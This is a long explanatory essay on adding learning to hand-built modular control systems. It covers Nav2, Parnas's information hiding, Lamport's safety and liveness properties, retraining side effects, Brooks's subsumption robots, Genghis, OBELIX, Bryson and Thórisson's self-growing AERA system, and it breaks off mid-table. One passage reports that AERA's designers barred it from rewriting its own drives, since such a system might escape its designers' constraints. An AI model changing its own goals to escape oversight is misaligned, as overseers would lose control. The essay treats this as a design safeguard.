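# Adding learning to hand-built modular control systems, and keeping its side effects within safe limits

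## How modular control systems are built, and what learning changes

A control architecture is the arrangement of parts that turns an agent's sensor readings into actions. The agent may be a robot, an aircraft, a car or a computer program. Engineers commonly build the architecture from modules, each with its own job and a defined interface, which is an agreed format for its inputs and outputs. In a robot, one module might detect obstacles in a camera image, a second might choose a route around them, and a third might drive the wheels.

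Machine learning can improve such a system from data where tuning by hand would be slow or hopeless. But engineers tune modules to one another, so a change that helps one module do its own job can still disrupt the others. This problem arose with self-adjusting flight controls in the 1960s, and in 2026 it affects robots, driverless cars and software agents built on language models. Engineers need to add learning while keeping its unwanted effects within limits stated in advance.

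### The parts of a simple robot

In a robot that delivers parcels on a university campus, for example, a perception module turns readings from cameras and laser scanners into a map of the surroundings. A planning module searches that map for a route, and a motor control module converts the route into wheel speeds many times a second. Modules can issue conflicting commands, such as when motor control commands full speed while a safety module commands a stop. Arbitration is the rule that determines which of them controls the robot at that moment.

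*The Marathon 2* (Macenski, Martín and colleagues, 2020) describes Navigation2, open-source software for mobile robots that has this general structure. Its perception module maintains a grid that marks occupied space. A planner searches the grid for the shortest route about once a second, and a controller uses nearby readings to compute the immediate path and speed. A behaviour tree, a branching list of tasks with fallbacks, activates these parts in turn. If planning fails, the tree first clears old obstacles from the grid. If the problem persists, it spins the robot on the spot, then waits for people to move out of the way. Two robots running the software covered a total of 37.4 miles among students on a campus.

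The documentation for Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* describes another module, which checks zones around the robot for obstacles. When the number of obstacle points in a zone reaches an engineer-set minimum, the monitor slows or stops the robot. If several zones trigger together, it applies the most restrictive command, so "stop" takes priority over "slow by half". The monitor sits below all the other modules in Nav2's design, and when no zone triggers, it passes the controller's speed command through unchanged. These rules fully specify the arbitration and take about a minute to read.

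The classic argument for dividing software in this way comes from Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*. He expected three benefits. Separate groups could write the modules with little communication, one module could change drastically without changes to the others, and a reader could study the system one module at a time. These benefits depend on how the system is divided. Parnas compared two designs for a small indexing program. In the first, each processing step was a module and all the modules read the same tables in memory, so changing how text was packed into memory would have meant changing every module. In the second, only one module depended on how the text was stored, and the others got characters by calling its functions, so the same change would have affected only that module. Parnas called this principle information hiding.

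Navigation2 puts its planner and controller behind standard plugin interfaces, so a user can swap one route-finding method for another without changing the rest of the system. This also makes testing easier, because a team can run a new planner on recorded maps and inspect its routes before any robot moves. Software agents are now built in a similar way. In the designs surveyed in *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a language model proposes an action, a checking module tests it against a fixed format and a set of rules, a tool carries it out, and a memory module records the result.

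### Where learning enters

A learned component is a module whose behaviour comes from data or experience instead of hand-written rules. The parcel robot's obstacle detector is a likely candidate for learning, because nobody can write rules that describe what every bicycle, pram and dog looks like.

The timing of learning affects what engineers can test. With training before deployment, they fit the detector to labelled images, freeze it, test it and install it. They may repeat this cycle every month, but they can test each version before it goes on the road. Online learning continues while the system is in use, so the detector that runs in the afternoon differs from the one that passed its tests in the morning, and any assurance has to cover versions that do not yet exist.

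How far the learning reaches matters just as much. If only the detector learns, it is trained towards a local aim, such as matching the labels on a set of images. Learning across the whole system would adjust the detector, planner and motor control together towards the owner's aim of delivering parcels without accidents. This is routine inside a single neural network, where the training method works backwards from the final error to calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter it. Hand-written modules generally break that calculation. A rule such as "brake if the score reaches 0.8" jumps from no to yes, so there is no gradual change in its output to show which way to adjust the parameters. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey of systems made of several interacting components, gives this as the reason such systems need other methods, such as having one language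 model write comments on how to revise another's instructions.

Most engineers therefore change one component at a time. The effects of a change depend on coupling, which is any way in which one module's behaviour affects another's, whether or not the designers intended it. The route that the planner sends to motor control is an intended coupling. An unintended coupling, not shown on any diagram, arises if a new planner takes so much processor time that the detector's results arrive late. A side effect is any change in the system's behaviour, other than the intended one, caused by changing a component.

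A module can do its own task well and still harm the system through its effect on other modules. *QUIVER* (2026) describes a production system in which one stage reordered retrieved material before a later stage generated the output. The reordering stage was the noisiest, with about twice the noise of the next. When the team removed it, output quality improved and repeated runs on the same input varied less. According to the paper, testing that stage alone would have shown it doing its assigned task. This is a single case, reported by the people whose method identified the stage, but it illustrates why a component's good test results are weak evidence about the whole system.

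### Stating a limit and checking it

To keep side effects within limits, engineers need to state those limits in a form they can check. A property is a precise statement of what the system must never do or must eventually do. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, called the first kind safety properties and the second kind liveness properties. For the parcel robot, a safety property is that it never drives into a person, and a liveness property is that it eventually reaches the address. Both are necessary, because a robot that stays in its garage satisfies the safety property but never reaches the address.

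*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the distinction precise. It treats a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property *P* as a set of such sequences. A system has the property if every run it can produce is in the set.

- *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a point of no return: some finite opening stretch after which no continuation, however good, brings the run back into *P*.
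- *P* is a liveness property if no finite opening stretch is ever beyond rescue: each one has at least one continuation that lies in *P*.

They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In "The robot keeps half a metre from people until it arrives, and it does arrive", the first half is the safety property and the second is the liveness property.

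A safety property is broken at a definite moment, so a test can catch the violation, and a run-time monitor can detect when one is near. No finite test can refute the claim that a robot will eventually arrive, because it might arrive after the test ends. Engineers therefore add a deadline. "The robot arrives within twenty minutes" is a safety property that a timed test can check.

Testing, unlike verification, samples the system's behaviour. If a robot meets 3,000 obstacles in trials and hits none, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the true collision rate is below about one in a thousand, provided the trials are independent and resemble real use. The result gives little information about kinds of obstacle that were absent from the trials, and it applies only to the version of the system that was tested.

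Verification means showing, by a written proof or an automatic search such as model checking, that a model of the system has the property in every run the model allows. Lamport wanted proofs because concurrent processes can interleave in too many ways to test exhaustively. Owicki and Lamport (1982) added that, in their experience, errors in such programs can survive very careful scrutiny.

Lamport's example of a producer and a consumer applies directly to modules. The producer puts messages into a buffer that holds a limited number, and the consumer takes them out. The safety property is that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. Lamport attached to each step of each process a statement about the buffer that should be true at that point. He first showed that, for each process taken alone, if the statement at one step is true, the statement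 at the next step will be true as well. But a step by the producer might falsify something the consumer relied on, so the second half of the proof checks that no step of either process can make the other's statements false.

If someone now rewrites the producer, they must redo its half of the proof and the check against the consumer, even though the consumer has not changed. Checking a property again after a change is called reverification, and the work it takes is one reason online learning is hard to combine with proof. The proof also depends on Lamport's assumption that reading or setting a shared variable happens in one indivisible step, so it does not apply as it stands to a machine where that is false.

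### Why an unchanged interface is not enough

Improving one part of a system can make the whole system worse, as an invented example shows. A robot's detector scores each object in view from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be an obstacle. The planner brakes when a score reaches 0.8, a threshold an engineer chose by trial with the old detector. Of 100 real obstacles, 90 reach the threshold, and the robot brakes for them.

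The team then retrains the detector on more data. The new version ranks objects better, meaning that a randomly chosen obstacle is more likely than before to score higher than a randomly chosen harmless object. But it also gives all objects lower scores. Only 70 of the 100 obstacles now reach 0.8, so the robot misses 30 instead of 10.

| Invented figures | Old detector, brake at 0.8 | New detector, brake at 0.8 | New detector, brake at 0.6 |
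|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles that trigger braking, of 100 | 90 | 70 | 95 |
| Harmless objects that trigger braking, of 100 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The last column shows that the new detector is the better component, since it beats the old one on both counts with a threshold of 0.6. The team's test didn't reveal the danger because it used a ranking measure, which depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged, but no object would reach 0.8.

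The meaning of a score of 0.8 changed, and the planner depended on that meaning even though the interface didn't specify it. An automatic format check would not catch the change, because both detectors take an image and return numbers between 0 and 1. If the scores had drifted upwards instead, the robot would have hit nobody, but it would have braked for shadows and never delivered its parcel.

The team could write the missing condition into the interface, for instance by requiring that at least 90 of 100 reference obstacles score 0.8 or more. That would catch this failure, but not a detector that reaches 0.8 on a different 90 obstacles and now misses cyclists, or one that takes twice as long to return a result. Parnas could hide the workings of his storage module because a short description covered everything the other modules needed from it. Learned components seldom allow such a description,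 because engineers turn to learning mostly where they cannot write down the desired behaviour.

This last point comes from *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google. The invented detector is a small example of what the paper reports from live systems. The paper calls the problem entanglement and summarizes it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The principle originally applied within a single model, which learns how much weight to give each of its inputs *x*₁ to *xₙ* in the presence of the others. If the distribution of *x*₁ shifts, or somebody adds or removes an input, the weights on all the rest may change. This holds both for models retrained in batches and for models that learn online.

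The paper also describes how a change in one part of a system can cause problems in another. It warns that a threshold set by hand may become invalid when the model behind it updates, as with the planner's threshold of 0.8. Fixing an input signal can cause problems too. If the signal has long been miscalibrated, the model that uses it has probably learned to allow for the error, so correcting the signal without notice can harm the model. Other programs, which the paper calls undeclared consumers, may read a model's output without its owners' knowledge. In the detector example, resetting the planner's threshold to 0.6 would repair the braking, but any speed limiter elsewhere in the robot that used the same score would still be set for the old scale.

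Sculley and colleagues suggested remedies for several of these: relearning thresholds on data held back from training, keeping a frozen copy of a signal until someone has vetted the new version, and limiting a system's actions, with an alarm when it reaches a limit. Their paper draws on engineering experience and does not measure how often such failures occur. The slogan is also too strong if taken literally, because a change that leaves a module's outputs and timing unchanged cannot disturb anything downstream. It is best read as advice to assume that a retrained model will have effects elsewhere until someone has checked.

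Measurements have since become available for language models, which are updated every few months. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied models that grade, from 0 to 3, how well a passage answers a search query. They kept the hand-written instructions fixed, swapped in successive versions of the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models, and compared the grades with those of human assessors on two datasets. They counted a regression whenever the older version matched the human grade and the newer one did not.

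Better averages concealed losses. When Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3 under a simple set of instructions, exact agreement with the human grades rose from 23% to 36% on the first dataset and from 24% to 41% on the second, yet 6.7% of the graded pairs regressed. Small updates could be gentler, and one step between neighbouring Gemini versions cost 2.3%. The move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini was much rougher. Agreement on the first dataset fell from 55.8% to 35.6%, and across both datasets 28.0% of pairs regressed. (The paper words these rates as shares of the older model's correct grades, but its own accuracy figures fit only if they are shares of all pairs.)

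Grading search results is very different from steering a vehicle, so the percentages do not carry over to robots, but the pattern resembles the detector's. Yu and colleagues also tested the GPT update with a second set of instructions, which has the model work through a list of questions about each passage. With those instructions, agreement on the first dataset rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. The same update therefore improved results with one hand-written module and worsened them with another, and the team could have learned which would happen only by testing the update and the module together.

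## Two robots that learned within hand-designed behaviours

One way to stop a change in one module from upsetting the others is to leave each module alone once it works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots at MIT on that principle. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) objected to the usual design, a chain of modules that runs from sensing through mapping and planning to motor control. Every module has to exist before the robot can run, and anyone who later improves one must either keep its interfaces the same or change the neighbouring modules too.

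### Layers that override one another

Brooks divided the robot's control into layers according to what the robot does. Level 0, the lowest, keeps it from touching anything. Level 1 makes it wander, and level 2 sends it towards distant places that look reachable. Level 0 works as a control system by itself, and each further layer adds to the ones below. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because a higher layer can take over, or subsume, the role of a lower one.

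Each layer consists of small modules joined by wires, which were physical at first and later became software connections. Each module is a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a few states and changes state when a message arrives or a set time passes. The modules share no memory, and no central program directs them. The wiring alone resolves conflicts between them. A suppressing wire replaces the messages entering a module with its own for a fixed time, and an inhibiting wire blocks the messages leaving a module.

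In level 0, for example, one module treats each obstacle the sonar detects as a force pushing the robot away, and adds up the forces. A module called Runaway steers the robot away when the total is large, and another stops it if something is directly ahead. Level 1 adds a module that picks a new heading about every ten seconds, and a module called Avoid that combines this heading with the force from level 0. Avoid's commands suppress Runaway's, so the robot steers around an obstacle instead of directly away from it. If Avoid stops sending commands, the suppression ends and Runaway takes over again. Brooks's robot ran for several hours in a laboratory and a machine room without a collision, although he noted that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow.

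This design left little room for learning. Brooks wrote of the debugged level 0, "We never alter that system." The upper layers depend on level 0 staying the same because they tap wires deep inside the lower ones. If level 0 learned to compute its forces on a smaller scale, the desired heading would dominate Avoid's sum and the robot would pass closer to obstacles, much as the retrained detector's lower scores made the parcel robot brake less often. The halting module would still work, since it doesn't use the forces. Brooks did suggest one way to add learning. With level 1 running, the robot tended to overshoot into places where Runaway had to react, and he proposed using those events to adjust some of the parameters.

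Other researchers soon put learning inside modules or layers. Bryson says in *Modularity and Specialized Learning* that this promising work faded because researchers were captivated by Brooks's more radical idea that a robot could work without central control and with hardly any internal representation of the world. With so little internal representation, a robot has almost nowhere to store what it learns.

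### Genghis learns when to move each leg

Maes and Brooks (1990), in *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors*, applied learning to arbitration. Their six-legged robot, Genghis, had hand-written movements, such as swinging one leg forward, and had to learn when to activate each one in order to walk. Touch sensors under the body gave negative feedback when the belly hit the ground, and a trailing wheel gave positive feedback when the robot moved forward.

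The learning had no central part. Each behaviour kept its own counts of how often feedback came while it was active and while it was not:

| | Behaviour active | Behaviour not active |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feedback | *j* | *k* |
| No positive feedback | *l* | *m* |

From these it computed a correlation between its own activity and the feedback:

(*jm* − *kl*) / √((*j* + *k*)(*l* + *m*)(*j* + *l*)(*k* + *m*))

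The result lies between −1 and 1. With invented counts of *j* = 30, *k* = 10, *l* = 10 and *m* = 30, it is 800/1,600, or 0.5. The program used a second table to calculate the correlation with negative feedback in the same way. A behaviour's relevance was its correlation with positive feedback minus its correlation with negative feedback. To update a table, the program reduced the old counts slightly and added the newest observation, so recent experience had more weight.

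A relevant behaviour can still be unreliable. Swinging the left front leg forward sometimes advances the robot and sometimes drops it on its belly, depending on which other legs are in the air. An unreliable behaviour monitored one condition at a time, such as whether a particular leg was raised, and measured how strongly it correlated with good or bad feedback. If the correlation was strong, the behaviour added the condition to its requirements for becoming active. The robot chose among the available behaviours partly at random, favouring the relevant and reliable ones.

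Genghis learned to walk in about ten minutes when each behaviour checked all the legs without preference, and in under two minutes when each checked neighbouring legs first. The robot learned a tripod gait, in which three feet stay on the ground while the other three legs swing. The engineers contributed a good deal to the faster time, because they knew that neighbouring legs matter most and built that into the search.

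The six legs are coupled through the robot's body, so what one behaviour learned changed the feedback the others were learning from. Maes and Brooks showed by trial that the learning settled down on this robot, but they did not prove that it must. Taylor's *Learning to Coordinate Behaviours on a Four-Legged Robot* tested the algorithm on a simulated four-legged robot, which could not learn to coordinate its legs so that it never fell over. (Taylor also built a physical robot but ran out of time to test it.) The algorithm's success depended on a body that could stay upright despite most mistakes. A six-legged robot can lift three legs and stand on the other three, whereas a four-legged robot can lift only one at a time and must keep its weight over the remaining three, which probably explains the difference.

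### OBELIX learns what to do within each behaviour

A year later, Mahadevan and Connell at IBM took the opposite approach in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Robotics by Exploiting the Subsumption Architecture* (1991). They fixed the arbitration by hand and let the robot learn the actions through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually chooses more often those that lead to more reward. This is slow on a robot because the reward for a complete task comes rarely, so they proposed giving each module its own simple reward, which it could receive often.

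Mahadevan and Connell's robot, OBELIX, was a round machine a foot across that pushed empty cartons around a cluttered laboratory. It had five actions: go forward, or turn left or right by 22 or 45 degrees. Each of its eight sonars detected whether something was near and whether something was a little further off. A BUMP signal showed that an object was touching the front, and a STUCK signal showed that the motor was straining. They split the task into three behaviours, listed here from highest priority to lowest.

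| Behaviour | When it applies | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Getting unwedged | While the robot is stalled, and for 5 steps afterwards | +1 for getting free and moving forward; −3 for staying stalled |
| Pushing | While the robot is pushing a box, and for 5 steps after losing contact | +1 for moving forward in contact with the box; −3 for losing contact |
| Finding | Always | +3 for moving forward so that the central front sonars report something near; −1 for moving forward when they don't; otherwise 0 |

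The highest-priority behaviour that applied took control. The five extra steps gave the pushing module a chance to correct its mistakes. Without them, it would have switched off as soon as it lost the box and would never have learned to recover it.

Each module learned by Q-learning, a method that stores a value *Q*(*x*, *a*) for taking action *a* in situation *x*. After each step the module receives a reward *r*, finds itself in a new situation *y*, and revises the stored value:

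*Q*(*x*, *a*) ← *Q*(*x*, *a*) + *β* [*r* + *γE*(*y*) − *Q*(*x*, *a*)]

Here *E*(*y*) is the value of the best action in the new situation, *γ* discounts later rewards, and *β* scales each correction. Suppose the pushing module's value for "forward" is 1. The robot moves forward, keeps contact, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in a situation whose best action has a value of 2. With *γ* = 0.9 and *β* = 0.5, the term in brackets is 1 + 1.8 − 1 = 1.8, and the value of "forward" rises from 1 to 1.9. The robot took the action with the highest value 90% of the time and a random one otherwise, to keep trying alternatives.

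The sensors gave 18 yes-or-no signals, which makes 262,144 possible situations, and a learning run lasted only 2,000 steps. The robot therefore had to apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. One version of the program compared two situations by counting the signals on which they differed. The researchers weighted the signals so that the program never treated two situations as similar if they differed in BUMP or STUCK. The other version clustered situations by statistical similarity.

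For comparison, Mahadevan and Connell trained a single learner on the whole task. It received a reward of 1 for each step on which it pushed a box and 0 otherwise. They then counted the pushing steps over the run.

| Steps spent pushing a box, of 2,000 | Three behaviours | Undivided learner |
|---|---|---|
| With clusters | 72 | 35 |
| With weighted differences | 65 | 27 |

Dividing the learner at least doubled the amount of pushing, even though only the undivided learner had been trained on the quantity in the table. Even the better learner spent under 4% of the run pushing, which Mahadevan and Connell attributed partly to the difficulty of detecting boxes by sonar.

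At finding boxes, both learning methods clearly beat random actions but fell short of the hand-written program. Across all three behaviours, the learned versions came close to the hand-written ones or beat them. Random actions did well at getting unwedged, because moving at random soon frees a stuck robot. A longer paper, *Automatic programming of behavior-based robots using reinforcement learning* (1992), added data from a simulator and reached the same conclusions.

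The experiment does not isolate the effect of dividing the task, because the three behaviours also had more informative rewards, including one for approaching an object, and a short memory (the five extra steps). An undivided learner with those rewards might have closed some of the gap. Mahadevan and Connell would probably reply that such rewards are easy to write only because the task is divided. That is a fair point about engineering, but it does not establish how much the division, the rewards and the memory each contributed.

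### Bryson's case for narrow learning

Joanna Bryson turned this kind of result into a general argument about design. She treats learning as a search through possibilities, whose number grows too fast for an agent to explore blindly. *What Kind of Models should be used for Representing Cognitive Phenomena* gives the example of an agent that knows 100 actions. Finding a one-step plan may take 100 tries, and a two-step plan 10,000. Any knowledge the designer builds in beforehand shrinks the search, and a module is a convenient place to put it. A module can hold the kind of memory that suits one learning task and only the sensor readings that task needs.

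Her method, behaviour-oriented design, divides a control system into modules according to what each has to remember. On one of her robots, a module kept the last few sonar readings and ignored a sudden jump until two more readings confirmed it. Another stored the places where the robot had a choice of direction and the direction it chose, which gave the robot a crude map.

A separate module handles arbitration by running hand-written plans. Bryson separates it because a behaviour can detect when it is able to act but often lacks the information to tell whether it should. For example, a robot patrolling corridors passes through the same junction several times, and the right turn depends on where it has already been. The plans are mostly short lists in order of priority. For example, a simulated hungry monkey eats a peeled banana if it has one, peels a banana if it has an unpeeled one, and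 otherwise goes to get one.

OBELIX supports the argument only on speed. Bryson offers working examples and design experience but no controlled comparison. OBELIX's rewards also show what can happen when the designer divides the task badly. A box tends to rotate unless the robot pushes through its centre, so the angle of approach affects how well the pushing goes. But the finding module controls the approach, and it earns the same +3 for a good angle as for a bad one. The pushing module receives the penalty when the box slips away, and that penalty never enters the finding module's values. A wall close ahead can also trigger the +3. More experience would only make the finding module better at earning its existing reward.

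The undivided learner had no such barrier, because its one reward covered the whole task and could in principle have shaped the approach as well, but it learned more slowly. A run of 2,000 steps is too short to show which design would be ahead after 200,000. Dividing the task quite possibly helped early on but would later have kept performance below what the undivided learner could reach.

In *The Behavior-Oriented Design of Modular Agent Intelligence*, Bryson calls deciding what belongs in a module the fundamental problem of the modular approach, and gives the designer rules for revising the first attempt. If a plan needs long and complicated conditions to trigger its steps, some of that work probably belongs in a behaviour. If one list of priorities grows beyond about seven items, it may be mixing two solutions to the same problem. The designer applies these rules between versions, while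 the agent itself learns only within the modules the designer has defined.

Bryson also concedes that hand-written plans prevent such agents from learning new tasks or new modules, which the AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson sees as a sign that these designs cannot grow. Bryson did build a model of how monkeys learn to rank objects, and it learned its own priorities among rules. But she doubted that this kind of learning belonged in agents that must respond in real time, because it is slow even with a lot of built-in guidance.

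### When the arbitration is learned too

Mahadevan and Connell had hoped to learn the priorities and the actions together. Staples (2026), in *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, does this in simulation. The agent looks for food in a flat world while avoiding obstacles and a moving predator. Four controllers (stabilise, avoid, approach and explore) each produce a proposed movement and a priority score. An arbiter converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the agent carries out the weighted average of the four proposals. Other modules, loosely based on parts of the insect brain, keep track of heading and store associations. A single reward trains the whole system, so a poor result can alter the arbiter as well as the controllers, which was impossible in OBELIX.

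| | Genghis | OBELIX | Staples's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division into behaviours | By hand | By hand | By hand |
| Actions within each behaviour | By hand | Learned | Learned |
| When each behaviour acts | Learned | By hand | Learned |
| Reward or feedback | By hand, shared | By hand, one per behaviour | By hand, shared |

Staples compared this agent with two undivided neural networks of similar size, one with a running memory and one without. Each design had six training runs from different random starting points, each about 307,000 simulated steps long. The modular agent had the best average score per episode at −2,799, compared with −3,778 for the network with memory and −4,728 for the one without.

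The modular agent clearly outscored the memoryless network, but that network's training was unstable, which makes it a weak comparison. The modular agent's lead over the network with memory is less certain. Its scores varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 964 against 628. A standard t-test on the published figures gives about a 7% chance of a gap this large if the two designs were equally good. In an earlier set of three runs, the modular agent also scored higher than the network with memory, but scores were far better overall, at −515 and −987 respectively, and the modular agent's varied less. The paper does not explain the difference between the two sets.

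None of these agents did the task well. Reaching the food earns 10 points, and each step spent close to the predator loses between 26 and 31. If the predator caused nearly all of the loss, the best agent's average score of −2,799 means that it spent roughly 90 to 108 steps of each episode, out of at most 256, within the predator's range. Staples limits the claim to this one task and this amount of training, and says that variation between runs remains a problem. The study also didn't include the same modules with a fixed order of priority, so its results don't show how much of the advantage came from learning the arbitration.

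By the end of training, one controller typically held about 99% of the weight at any moment. The training method directly rewarded concentrating the weight on one controller. The 99% figure does not show that the right controller took over at the right time, because it would be the same if one controller dominated throughout. Staples acknowledges that selective arbitration does not guarantee good switching.

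Replacing hand-set priorities with a learned arbiter also makes the robot's behaviour harder to predict. Anyone can read OBELIX's priorities and see that getting unwedged always overrides pushing, just as "stop" always overrides "slow by half" in Nav2's collision monitor. In Staples's agent, whether "avoid" outweighs "approach" depends on some 476,000 trained parameters, and further training can change the result. Averaging adds another hazard when the weights are close, because a proposal to pass an obstacle on the left and another to pass it on the right can combine into a course straight ahead. One of the remedies Staples suggests testing is a reflex pathway for escaping the predator, which would be similar to the overrides that Brooks wired by hand.

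## Thórisson's argument that hand-built systems cannot learn as a whole

Kristinn Thórisson had built modular AI systems by hand for nearly two decades when he decided that the method could not lead to general intelligence. In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.*, Thórisson (2009) called this method constructionist, because people design the architecture and write each module. He wanted to replace it with a constructivist method, in which a system would start from a small amount of code and build most of itself. He accepted that hand-built systems can learn particular skills, as Genghis and OBELIX did. But he argued that such learning stays within the parts the programmers chose for it, so the system as a whole cannot grow beyond their plan.

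### A robot and a radio host

Thórisson argued mainly from two systems he helped build. One was the software that let Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO play a memory card game with people. *Cognitive Map Architecture* (Ng-Thow-Hing, Thórisson and colleagues, 2009) gives the software's modules four roles: perception, knowledge of the surroundings, decision-making, and expression through speech and movement. For example, one module found the cards on the table, and another applied the rules of the game.

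The modules communicated through two shared message boards, one for the state of the surroundings and one for short-lived commands. Each module posted certain types of messages and received the types it subscribed to. Senders and receivers had no direct links, so engineers could restart a module, or replace it with one that had the same interface, without disturbing the rest. They could usually connect an existing program within a few days.

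The modules still depended on a shared list of message types and on what each type contained. For example, a message about a table gave its length and width. If the table detector had learned a richer description of tables, the other modules could not have used it until a programmer changed those modules. Some parts could change while the robot ran. Thórisson's example is the indexers, which catalogued what the robot perceived.

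The other system was a radio-show host named Askur, which learned when to speak. People pause mid-sentence as well as at the end, so a host that responds to every silence will interrupt, and one that always waits a full second will seem slow. Habits also vary between people and cultures, so Jonsdottir and Thórisson (2012), in *A Distributed Realtime Dialogue Architecture for Dynamically Learning Polite Human Turntaking*, favoured learning during the conversation.

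In *Teaching Computers to Conduct Spoken Interviews*, Jonsdottir and Thórisson (2009) describe how this worked. Askur had 35 modules. When the other person fell silent, it examined the pitch of the last 300 milliseconds of their speech. The pitch could be rising, level or falling, and could end above, near or below that person's average. For each of these nine patterns, a learning module estimated the value of eight possible waiting times, from 10 to 1,280 milliseconds. The module used Q-learning, as OBELIX did, and had at most 72 values to learn.

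The penalty was one point per millisecond for a wait that caused no interruption, and 3,000 points for an interruption. Suppose waiting 160 milliseconds leads to an interruption one time in ten. The average penalty is then 0.9 × 160 + 0.1 × 3,000 = 444 points, which is better than the 640 points for a 640-millisecond wait that never interrupts. If interruptions happen two times in ten, the average rises to 728 points, and the longer wait is better. The designers' choice of points therefore determined how much interrupting was acceptable.

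Askur interviewed ten Icelandic volunteers in English over Skype, asking each the same 30 questions. After eight or nine interviews, over 60% of its pauses before speaking were shorter than half a second, compared with 70% in a study of people talking face to face. It had learned to wait only 38 milliseconds when a speaker's pitch fell and ended below average. It did not interpret the answers, because it always had another question ready.

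The learning module published its estimates, and separate decision modules used them. Nothing Askur learned could change its questions, its pitch categories or the connections between modules. This kept side effects small, because a bad estimate could only make Askur interrupt or hesitate. But Thórisson saw the restriction as a problem because it prevented the system from learning as a whole.

### The case against fixed modules

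The largest systems Thórisson's group had built contained over 80 modules. Most modules were a few pages of code, but two or three had thousands of lines. His argument from this experience has five steps.

1. Programmers who write modules by hand fix the data formats that the modules exchange, and each module comes to depend on the formats of others.
2. A module therefore cannot change its own inputs and outputs beyond what its programmer foresaw. Bought-in software, such as a speech recognizer, is often closed even to the engineers.
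3. General intelligence needs functions that cut across all the modules. One is attention, which directs computing time to whatever matters most. Another is learning that can improve any part of the system.
4. These functions need patterns of communication that change as the system runs. Large modules with fixed connections cannot provide them, and cannot reorganize themselves to do so.
5. Better ways of building by hand do not remove the limit. They bring at best linear improvement, while the problems caused by interactions between modules grow exponentially.

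Attention shows why such functions are hard to add. Suppose ASIMO hears a crash during the card game. It should spend less computing time on the cards and more on sound and on vision in the direction of the crash. Each module would need to report how much computing time its work needs and how urgent that work is, and to do less on request. In a hand-built system, somebody has to write all of that into 80 modules and revise it whenever one of them changes.

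The fifth step rests on about a decade of work with the Constructionist Design Methodology, which Thórisson developed with collaborators. Engineers using it add modules step by step to a network of named modules that exchange messages. Thórisson reports that it could support systems with millions of lines of code, running on clusters of computers. But he gives no measurements for either the linear gains or the exponential problems. The number of pairs of modules grows only with the square of the number of modules, so eighty modules form 3,160 pairs. Exponential growth would require larger groups of modules to interact in ways that checking pairs does not reveal, and although this does happen, he does not show how often.

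Thórisson explained why he gave up the method in *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He says he had wanted systems that could handle unforeseen tasks after leaving the laboratory, without constant help from their designers. He tried to extend his method to achieve this but found no way to do so. He and his collaborator Eric Nivel concluded that every method that relies on an outside designer had the same fault.

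The argument is weakest at the fourth step, because a system can learn as a whole without reorganizing itself. In a neural network, engineers fix the layers and the format of the numbers that pass between them, yet training adjusts every layer towards one aim. Staples's simulated agent did this on a small scale when a single reward trained its controllers and its arbiter together. Fixed connections do prevent a system from adding a module or a new kind of message. But Thórisson needs a further argument that general intelligence requires such changes, and he offers this part as an assumption: that the necessary architecture is too complex for any hand-building method to reach. (Bryson's reply is that the designer's divisions are what make learning fast enough to be useful.)

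### AERA, a system that grows from a seed

Thórisson, Nivel and others built their alternative, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture (AERA), in a European research project. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that starts from a "seed" written by its designers. The seed contains a few commands, some categories of sensor data, some initial knowledge and a few top-level goals, called drives.

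AERA learns small pieces of code called models. Each model links two patterns, such as "command the hand to move to a place" and "the hand is at that place". If AERA observes the first pattern, it predicts the second, and if the second is a goal, it makes the first a subgoal. AERA plans by chaining models together, so it has no separate planning module.

When a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly, a small program examines the events that came before, discards those that existing models already explain, and builds new candidate models from the rest, assuming that earlier events may have caused later ones. Many of these guesses are wrong, so the system records how often each model predicts correctly, relies more on the successful ones and eventually deletes the failures.

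The models are deliberately tiny. They have consistent running times, which lets a scheduler rank many jobs by urgency and expected value and drop the least useful when time runs short. Attention then results from scheduling across the entire system, so nobody has to build it into each module. Small models are also easier to replace without disturbing others.

AERA records each use of a model and treats the record like any other input, so it can learn about its own operation the same way it learns about the world. For example, if it finds from these records that it is missing deadlines, it can lower the priority of some drives or run fewer models.

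Two parts stay fixed: the executive, which is the program that runs the models, and the management of the drives. Nivel and colleagues exclude the management of the drives from rewriting because a system that could change its own motivations might escape its designers' constraints.

They also explain why continual rewriting should not wreck AERA. A new model starts with a low reliability score, so it has little influence until evidence supports it, and AERA removes a model only after poor results. They contrast this reliance on experience with the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody had implemented one, and the proofs looked extremely hard to find.

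However, a bad model may have to cause bad behaviour before the system removes it. This is tolerable in a conversation, but not when a robot must never drive into a person. Nivel and colleagues restrict AERA to missions that do not need strict determinism, so the system may respond differently when the same situation recurs. They still want such systems to eventually control machines such as cars and power grids.

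### Learning to give an interview

Nivel and colleagues tested an AERA system called S1 on conversation. Two people talked through a simulated video conference, each seeing the other as an animated figure behind a table of objects. S1 received the positions of their heads and hands, the words from a speech recognizer, and the pitch and timing of their voices. After observing them, it took the place of one person and talked to the other.

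| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Ask for blocks and balls to be moved, or move them | Ask or answer questions about recycling |
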